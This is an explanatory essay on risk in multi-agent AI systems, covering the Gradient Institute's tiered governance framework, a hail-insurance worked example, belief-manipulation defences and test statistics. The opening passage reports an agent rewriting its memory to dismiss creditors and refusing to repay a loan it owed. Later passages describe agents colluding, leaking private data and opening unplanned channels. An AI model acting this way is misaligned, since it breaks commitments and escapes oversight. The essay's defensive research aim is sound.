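Meanwhile, a third agent, running on GLM-5.2 and responsible for the agents' wellbeing, described the users' messages as a coordinated pressure campaign. Half an hour later, Opus 4.6 changed a line in its memory from ignoring all spam to ignoring all pressure from the "loan campaign". The next day, it said it would not repay the loan even if someone gave it the full amount.

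The observer thinks the new note led the agent, which had meant to repay, to decide against it. The timing fits, but Opus 4.6 also gave a simpler reason when it said that repaying would use up most of its balance and work against its goal of making money. The note may have made it easier to dismiss people who were only asking it to keep its word. Their messages came through the same website as the break-in, and the agents had no reliable way to tell creditors from thieves.

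### Watching and experimenting

Live systems produce cases that test designers would be unlikely to think of, such as an agent arguing with an imaginary twin or searching four days for an empty file. These cases arise because live systems run for a long time and include people with their own goals. Live systems also show what happens afterwards, such as an agent rebuilding a missing list from its own inbox.

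But a live system runs only once, so the episode cannot show whether the false notes alone would have kept the search going. All four agents had the note, and o3 was still taking part while the others searched. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) describes an experiment that could separate the effect of a false belief from the effect of its source's continued presence. Some agents in a simulated network spread fabricated claims until the researchers withdraw those agents and measure whether the honest ones still accept the claims. As with other planted errors, the researchers know what is false and where it started.

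Observation can also suggest an experiment. When the Village's agents competed at computer games, some announced which games they were winning, and others switched to those games and scored higher. AI Digest repeated the contest without the shared chat, and the agents stuck with whichever game they had found first, according to its review, quoted in *Why we need a machine sociology #4* (2026). The comparison supports the idea that the chat caused the switching, and the higher scores show that copying can help.

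Records matter for both methods. One organisation runs all the agents in AI Village, so it can offer researchers a nearly complete archive from April 2025 onwards, including the agents' memories. Several owners can create a similar archive if they agree in advance. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week study in which 35 laboratories ran 936 agents that shared a server for their papers. The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files behind them, and the studies, code, reviews and chat logs are public.

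The bike maker has no such agreement with the vendor, but it can save a daily copy of its own agents' memories. If the 40,000 figure turns out to be wrong, it can restore the copy from the day before the figure arrived and rerun the market study without that figure. It cannot do the same for the vendor's agent, which may still have the figure in memory and give it to the next customer.

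## A risk framework for agents that cross organisational boundaries

The bike maker can restore its own agents' memories but not the vendor's. A firm can work out such limits before it connects its agents to anyone else's. To help with this, Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote an August 2026 report that describes a method for listing what could go wrong in a system of agents and who could do something about it. The report draws on published studies and conversations with companies but has no experiments of its own, so the best way to judge the method is to try it on a system.

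### Three tiers

The method starts by identifying the least governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent and can inspect, change or stop any of them. Under federated governance, several organisations run their own agents but follow agreed rules on shared infrastructure, as sellers do in an online marketplace. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine even though two national regulators are involved, because both follow a shared framework. In open environments, nobody sets common rules, and an agent may interact with unknown agents.

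The tier depends on what an organisation connects its agents to, not on how capable they are. It can change without anyone deciding to change it. For example, a firm may build a service agent for human customers and treat the system as its own. If a customer then uses an agent to contact it, the system includes an agent that the firm does not govern. Each tier adds risks to those of the tier before it, so agents that interact with unknown parties can still fail in all the ways that agents within one firm can.

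### From a risk factor to someone who can act

A risk factor is a condition that makes a failure more likely, such as agents passing free text to one another, but it can be present for years without causing one. A failure mode is a specific way the system fails, such as an agent acting on a misread message. Prevention controls make the failure less likely, and recovery controls detect it and limit the damage. Both need foundations such as logs and agent identities, and firms need tests to check whether their controls work.

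The analyst then names the party that can apply each control, because some controls depend on another firm's cooperation. A shared log, for example, does not work if the other firm will not share its records.

The analyst also has to look at how the system is managed. This means checking whether the firm can tell which agent caused an outcome (attribution) and who authorised it (authorisation), whether a person can follow events in time to step in (oversight), and whether anyone has tested the agents together (evaluation). Reid and colleagues use these terms for the four practices and list ways in which each one fails.

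### One hail claim

Suppose a homeowner tells an insurer that hail has broken her roof tiles. The insurer's claims agent asks a roofing firm's agent what caused the damage and the price of the repair, and asks a public data agent what the weather records suggest. If the claims agent is at least 95% sure that hail was the cause, it approves the payment without human review. The roofing firm's agent also consults the public data agent before it answers, but does not tell the claims agent.

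| From | To | What passes | Stated confidence | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowner | Claims agent | Photos and the date of the damage | None | Was the policy in force on that date? |
| Public data agent | Repairer's agent | Hail broke the tiles | 80% | None that the insurer can see |
| Public data agent | Claims agent | Hail broke the tiles | 80% | None |
| Repairer's agent | Claims agent | Hail broke the tiles, and the repair costs €6,000 | 90% | Does the price match a price list? |
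| Claims agent | Payment agent | Pay €6,000 | None | Is the amount within the limit? |

If the claims agent starts from even odds and treats the two reports it receives as independent, it calculates

$$\frac{0.8}{0.2}\times\frac{0.9}{0.1}=4\times 9=36,\qquad \frac{36}{37}\approx 97\%$$

and pays. But the repairer's 9 to 1 already includes the 4 to 1 from the weather records. The correct figure is 90%, and a person should have looked at the claim. The photos alone justify odds of only 2.25 to 1, or 69%.

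Each check in the table covers one part of the work, but nobody checks whether a storm broke the tiles before the homeowner bought the policy. The claim could therefore pass every check even if the insurer should reject it. Reid and colleagues call this a "task verification gap".

### Failure modes, controls and tests

The next table assumes that the insurer and the roofers use a shared claims platform, which puts them in the federated tier.

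| Risk factor | Failure mode | Control | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two reports share a hidden source | The claims agent is too sure | Agents list their sources | Give the data agent a false record and see whether the claims agent passes 95% |
| Nobody checks the whole claim | The insurer pays for old damage | Compare the final decision with the policy | Plant claims with old damage |
| Firms use one word in different senses | The repairer starts work too early | Agree on definitions, and confirm terms before work starts | Replay past jobs with unclear wording |
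| The repairer earns more from bigger jobs | Its agent exaggerates the damage | Inspect a sample of roofs | Compare quotes with inspections |
| The agent checks its authority only once | It approves more than it may | Check again at the moment of payment | Lower the limit halfway through a claim |
| One agent handles many customers' data | It reveals private details to a repairer | Replace the details with placeholders | Try to extract them in a long conversation |

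Reid and colleagues give "authorised" as an example of a term whose meaning can differ between firms. If the insurer's agent uses it to mean that an inspection may go ahead, but the repairer's agent takes it as an order to start work, the repairer may have removed the roof before anyone notices. The insurer cannot reverse this by correcting its own records. Reid and colleagues illustrate outdated authority with a purchasing agent whose owner lowers its limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation that lasts several days. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it signs for more than the new limit.

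Their catalogue does not include the hidden shared source in this form. Its entry on false consensus attributes the problem to agents that share a model or defer to one another, and does not mention agents that consulted the same source. They recommend labelling where shared files came from, but under a different failure. They say the catalogue is selective, so an analyst who only checks its entries could miss the main problem with the hail claim.

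Controls can also interfere with one another. Reid and colleagues strongly recommend replacing free text with structured forms, which would stop an agent from leaving out the price. But a form with boxes for cause, cost and confidence has no place for "the tiles look weathered", so it needs a box for doubts and another for sources. Even then, an agent could still enter the vendor's figure of 40,000 cargo bikes in any form. Reid and colleagues also suggest rewording messages to disrupt malicious instructions, and shortening the history of a discussion to make agents less likely to drift into agreement. Either step could delete doubts that a later agent needs to see.

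Human review has a different weakness, which is that reviewers can be overloaded. On an ordinary day with 100 claims, 20 of which need review, one reviewer who can handle 50 is enough. After a hailstorm, 2,000 claims may arrive in a day, and the 400 that need review would take eight reviewers. If the insurer has only one, that person will either fall behind or start approving claims without reading them. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer and slowing the agents down when claims exceed it. They also suggest slipping known errors into the queue to see how many the reviewers catch.

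### How the answer changes from tier to tier

| The insurer's question | It runs every agent | The agents share a platform | The repairer's agent is a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the reports share a source? | Read the logs | Require signed records of sources | Assume that they did |
| What does "authorised" mean? | Define it | Agree on a definition | Have a person confirm every order |
| Who sent this quote? | Look up the agent | Check the platform's register | Check a voluntary credential, if there is one |
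| Can it reverse a mistake? | Often, by restoring an earlier state | During an agreed waiting period | Probably not, so delay payment |
| How can it test the system? | Run all the agents in a sandbox | Hold joint tests | Build imitation repairers and attack its own agent |

Reid and colleagues see two ways to operate among strangers, apart from avoiding them altogether. The insurer can restrict its agent to collecting quotes, so that it cannot order work or pay. This is safer but loses much of the time the agent was meant to save. Or the insurer can let its agent do more but deal only with agents that follow the same voluntary standards, which requires trusted registers and reputation systems. Parts of this exist for payments. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets a shop and the banks see that an agent made a purchase. It does not help the insurer find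 out whether ten roofers who vouch for one another are really one agent with ten names.

A real insurer would probably have links in all three tiers: to its own payment agent, to the roofers on the platform, and to a data agent it found in a public directory. If it signs a contract with the data provider, that link moves from the open tier to the federated one, and if it keeps its own copy of the weather records, it no longer needs the outside agent. Changing a link like this may reduce risk more than adding several controls to it.

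### Sorting by goals instead of reach

The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 study of multi-agent risks identifies three failure modes based on the agents' goals. In miscoordination, agents with the same goals fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate when they should not. The study also lists seven risk factors: unequal information, network effects, selection pressures that favour harmful behaviour, destabilising feedback, difficulty making credible promises, groups that develop goals or abilities of their own, and security weaknesses that come from having many agents.

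Under the foundation's scheme, an exaggerated quote counts as conflict, and roofers keeping their prices high together counts as collusion. Reid and colleagues put both under "strategic and incentive failures". They also treat destabilising dynamics as a type of failure, while the foundation treats them as a risk factor. Anyone combining incident counts from both schemes would therefore have to reclassify the incidents first.

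The foundation's categories better explain why a failure happens, and they suggest remedies such as changing how the insurer pays its roofers. But they require some knowledge of the agents' goals, so the tiers are easier to apply when choosing controls. The insurer may not know whether a wrong quote came from greed or a misread photo, but it can check its contracts to find out who has the power to correct the quote.

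### Tests in stages

In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues recommend four stages for collecting evidence about a system that one organisation controls. The insurer would begin with simplified simulations, then run its agents on realistic claims in a sandbox, then try them on a small number of real claims under close supervision, and finally use them in full while monitoring them. If the results of one stage differ from those of the previous stage, the insurer should find out why before continuing. A pilot can look better than normal use because the extra supervisors catch mistakes that nobody would catch later.

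At every stage, the insurer has to ask whether the test supports the conclusion it wants to draw. Reid and colleagues call this validity and divide it into five kinds. The first three concern whether the test claims cover the situations that matter, whether good scores predict good results, and whether the test measures the right thing. A count of messages that express agreement, for example, would be a poor measure of coordination. The other two concern whether results from the sandbox hold outside it, and what happens if the insurer relies on the test and the test is wrong.

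One of their examples extends the planted-error method by measuring the error's financial cost. A forecasting agent misreads a figure of "105K units", and the testers add up the resulting material, overtime and shipping costs. They also time how long a manager takes to trace the problem back to that figure.

To allow for the difference between a simulation and reality, Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate $p$ in the simulation by a safety factor $n$. If 6 of 300 simulated claims end in a wrong payment, $p$ is 2%, and with $n=5$ the insurer should plan for 10%. But if no claim goes wrong, the estimate is zero for any $n$. The insurer should then use the highest failure rate that is still plausible. With 95% confidence, that is

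$$1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 1\%$$

and multiplying by 5 gives 5%. The simulation cannot show whether 5 is the right factor. A pilot can help, since a failure rate of 4% there and 2% in the simulation would suggest a factor of 2, or somewhat more once the extra supervision ends.

### Delegating only what someone can check

Tomašev and colleagues propose a more direct rule for hand-offs, "contract-first decomposition", under which an agent may delegate a task only if someone can verify the result, and must otherwise split the task further. The claims agent cannot verify an answer to "Did hail break these tiles?" It could instead ask whether radar recorded large hail within a kilometre, whether the price fits the price list, and whether the breaks look fresh. Software can check the radar record and the price, but judging the breaks takes a roofer's expertise, so the agent would assign that part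 to a person.

A contract then sets out each agent's role, budget and permissions, how often it reports, and what happens if either side backs out. The delegating agent monitors progress and can switch to another supplier. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter limits on irreversible tasks. They also want agents to question requests that are permitted but ambiguous, so a repairer's agent would ask what "authorised" meant before anyone went onto the roof.

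The rule has a gap, because the overall result can be wrong even if every part is correct. Hail fell, the price is fair and the breaks look fresh, but the damage may date from a storm two days before the policy began. Splitting a task also creates more hand-offs, where agents lose information. Tomašev and colleagues accept that the process adds too much overhead for small, routine tasks. Their paper proposes a design but reports no experiments, so it is unknown how well agents would split tasks or whether better checking would make up for the extra hand-offs.

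Other papers explain in more detail how to grant authority. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) extends existing login and permission protocols so that a service can see who authorised an agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a credential that a person issues to one particular agent for a set period and can revoke early. The insurer could use one to let its claims agent approve up to €6,000 until Friday. Revoking a credential is harder in an open system because, as Reid and colleagues note, there is no reliable way to notify everyone who might check it. Short expiry periods help but are awkward for agents that run for months. A valid credential also shows only that the agent may pay the claim, so it doesn't help establish whether hail broke the tiles.

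### Recording why a belief changed

*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a record of every claim that an agent stores and acts on. The record holds the strength of the belief, the uncertainty about it, the evidence, the reliability of the source, and how open the belief is to manipulation. When a message arrives, a language model proposes a change to the agent's beliefs. Software then traces the evidence to its origin and does not treat reports with the same origin as independent. It accepts the change, reduces it, holds it for checking or rejects it.

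The largest change it allows is

$$B=\eta\,Q\,(1-u)(1-r)$$

where $Q$ is the quality of the verified evidence, $u$ is the uncertainty about the claim, $r$ measures pressure in the message, such as false urgency, and $\eta$ is a scale that the designer sets. Suppose the claims agent is 80% sure that hail broke the tiles, and the repairer's report would raise this to 97%. With $Q=0.4$, $u=0.3$, $r=0.2$ and $\eta=0.5$, the limit is 11 percentage points, so the agent stops at 91% and a person sees the claim. With $\eta=1$, the limit is 22 points and the payment goes through. The outcome therefore depends on a setting that the insurer would have to tune by trial. The formula also allows smaller changes when uncertainty is high, although an agent that knows little should usually move furthest when good evidence arrives.

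Tracing where information came from may matter more than the formula. If the repairer's agent does not give a source for its information, the system marks the origin as unknown and holds any important change until someone has checked it. In this example, that would stop the 97%.

Li and colleagues tested this most directly, with one agent running on GPT-4o mini over four rounds. Some attacks repeated one source under several names, and others shifted a belief in small steps.

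| Defence | Unsafe changes accepted, out of 240 | Legitimate changes blocked, out of 219 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 0 |
| List of verified sources | 24 | 0 |
| Classifier that uses data about sources | 20 | 10 |
| Full system | 0 | 0 |
| Full system without the checks for shared origins and gradual build-up | 74 | 0 |

Without those two checks, the rest of the system stopped no attacks. This is partly by design, since the researchers had matched the attacks and the legitimate changes on the amount of evidence and the stated reliability of the sources. The perfect score therefore comes from two checks tested against the kinds of attack they were built to catch. Zero failures out of 240 is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to 1.6%.

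The other tests are less informative about shared beliefs. The system blocked all 400 attacks that tried to make an agent choose a harmful tool, but so did a plain list of trusted tools. On 1,013 requests that combined images with deception, it cut unsafe responses from 67.9% to 8.2% and blocked 2.5% of harmless requests. A stricter setting cut unsafe responses to 1.8% but blocked 18.7% of harmless requests in a separate sample. The insurer would need a test in which a group of agents pass beliefs to one another, and the only such tests were simulations whose rules the researchers wrote themselves.

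### Choosing controls without failure rates

The size of a risk depends on how likely a failure is and how much harm it does. Reid and colleagues cite some rates from laboratory tests, such as agents leaking private details in about 40% of meeting summaries despite instructions not to. They also cite a study in which poor coordination between agents caused about a third of the failures in multi-agent systems, but this figure doesn't measure how often tasks fail. Neither figure helps the insurer much in estimating the risk for roofs.

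Without its own rates, the insurer often cannot rank its risks. Suppose it believes that 1% of claims end in a wrong payment of €6,000, and that 0.2% end with a roofer stripping a sound roof, which costs €20,000. The expected costs are €60 and €40 per claim. If the true rates are 0.5% and 0.4%, the expected costs are €30 and €80, and the order reverses. The insurer can rank two failures without rates only if one is clearly both more likely and more costly. For instance, a wrong payment to a stranger is probably both more likely and harder to recover than one to a roofer under contract.

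But choosing a control does not always require a ranking. If a review costs €30 and catches 80% of wrong payments of €6,000, it pays for itself once the share of wrong payments exceeds

$$\frac{30}{0.8\times 6{,}000}\approx 0.6\%$$

The insurer only needs to know whether the error rate is above or below 0.6%. About 480 simulated claims without an error would put the simulated rate below that line with 95% confidence. With a safety factor of 5, the insurer would need about 2,400 error-free claims.

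Reid and colleagues leave the choice of controls to the organisation, which also has to decide where the system ends, how much harm is acceptable and which evidence to trust. Some of their own evidence needs checking. They report that, across more than 350 models, pairs of models agreed 60% of the time when both were wrong. That figure comes from the smaller of two comparisons in a study by Kim, Garg and colleagues, and the larger one gave a lower rate. Reid and colleagues' recommendation to mix models may therefore rest on a somewhat exaggerated problem.

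The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 exposes a weakness in the tiers. OpenAI owned all the agents, so the system belonged in the singular tier, yet the agents had opened a channel the company had not planned. Reid and colleagues introduce agents opening new channels as a risk factor only in the federated tier, so an analyst working through the singular tier's list would not have found it. It would be safer to assign a tier based on everything the agents could reach, rather than what the owner meant them to reach.

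### When nobody has reach over the whole system

Some gaps remain however carefully the insurer chooses. Suppose the public data agent starts to misread a radar feed and reports hail where only rain fell. Forty insurers each pay a few more claims than usual and put it down to bad luck. Nobody sees the whole pattern or has the authority to stop the data agent or recall the reports it has already sent.

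Reid and colleagues list what is missing in such cases: a trusted body to issue identities to agents, reputation systems that fake members cannot inflate, monitoring of the whole population, and a way to halt a failure across several platforms. Websites faced a similar identity problem until Let's Encrypt began to issue free certificates automatically, but agents have no equivalent. A stock exchange can suspend trading when prices collapse because it runs the market, but nobody runs the open internet. An operator who shut down a service that many firms use might also be liable for the interruption.

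The insurer can still limit its own losses, for example by capping the automatic payments that depend on any one outside source at €300,000 a day (50 claims of €6,000) and sending any further claims to a person. The cap would not correct the radar error for the other thirty-nine insurers, who would learn of it only if somebody told them.
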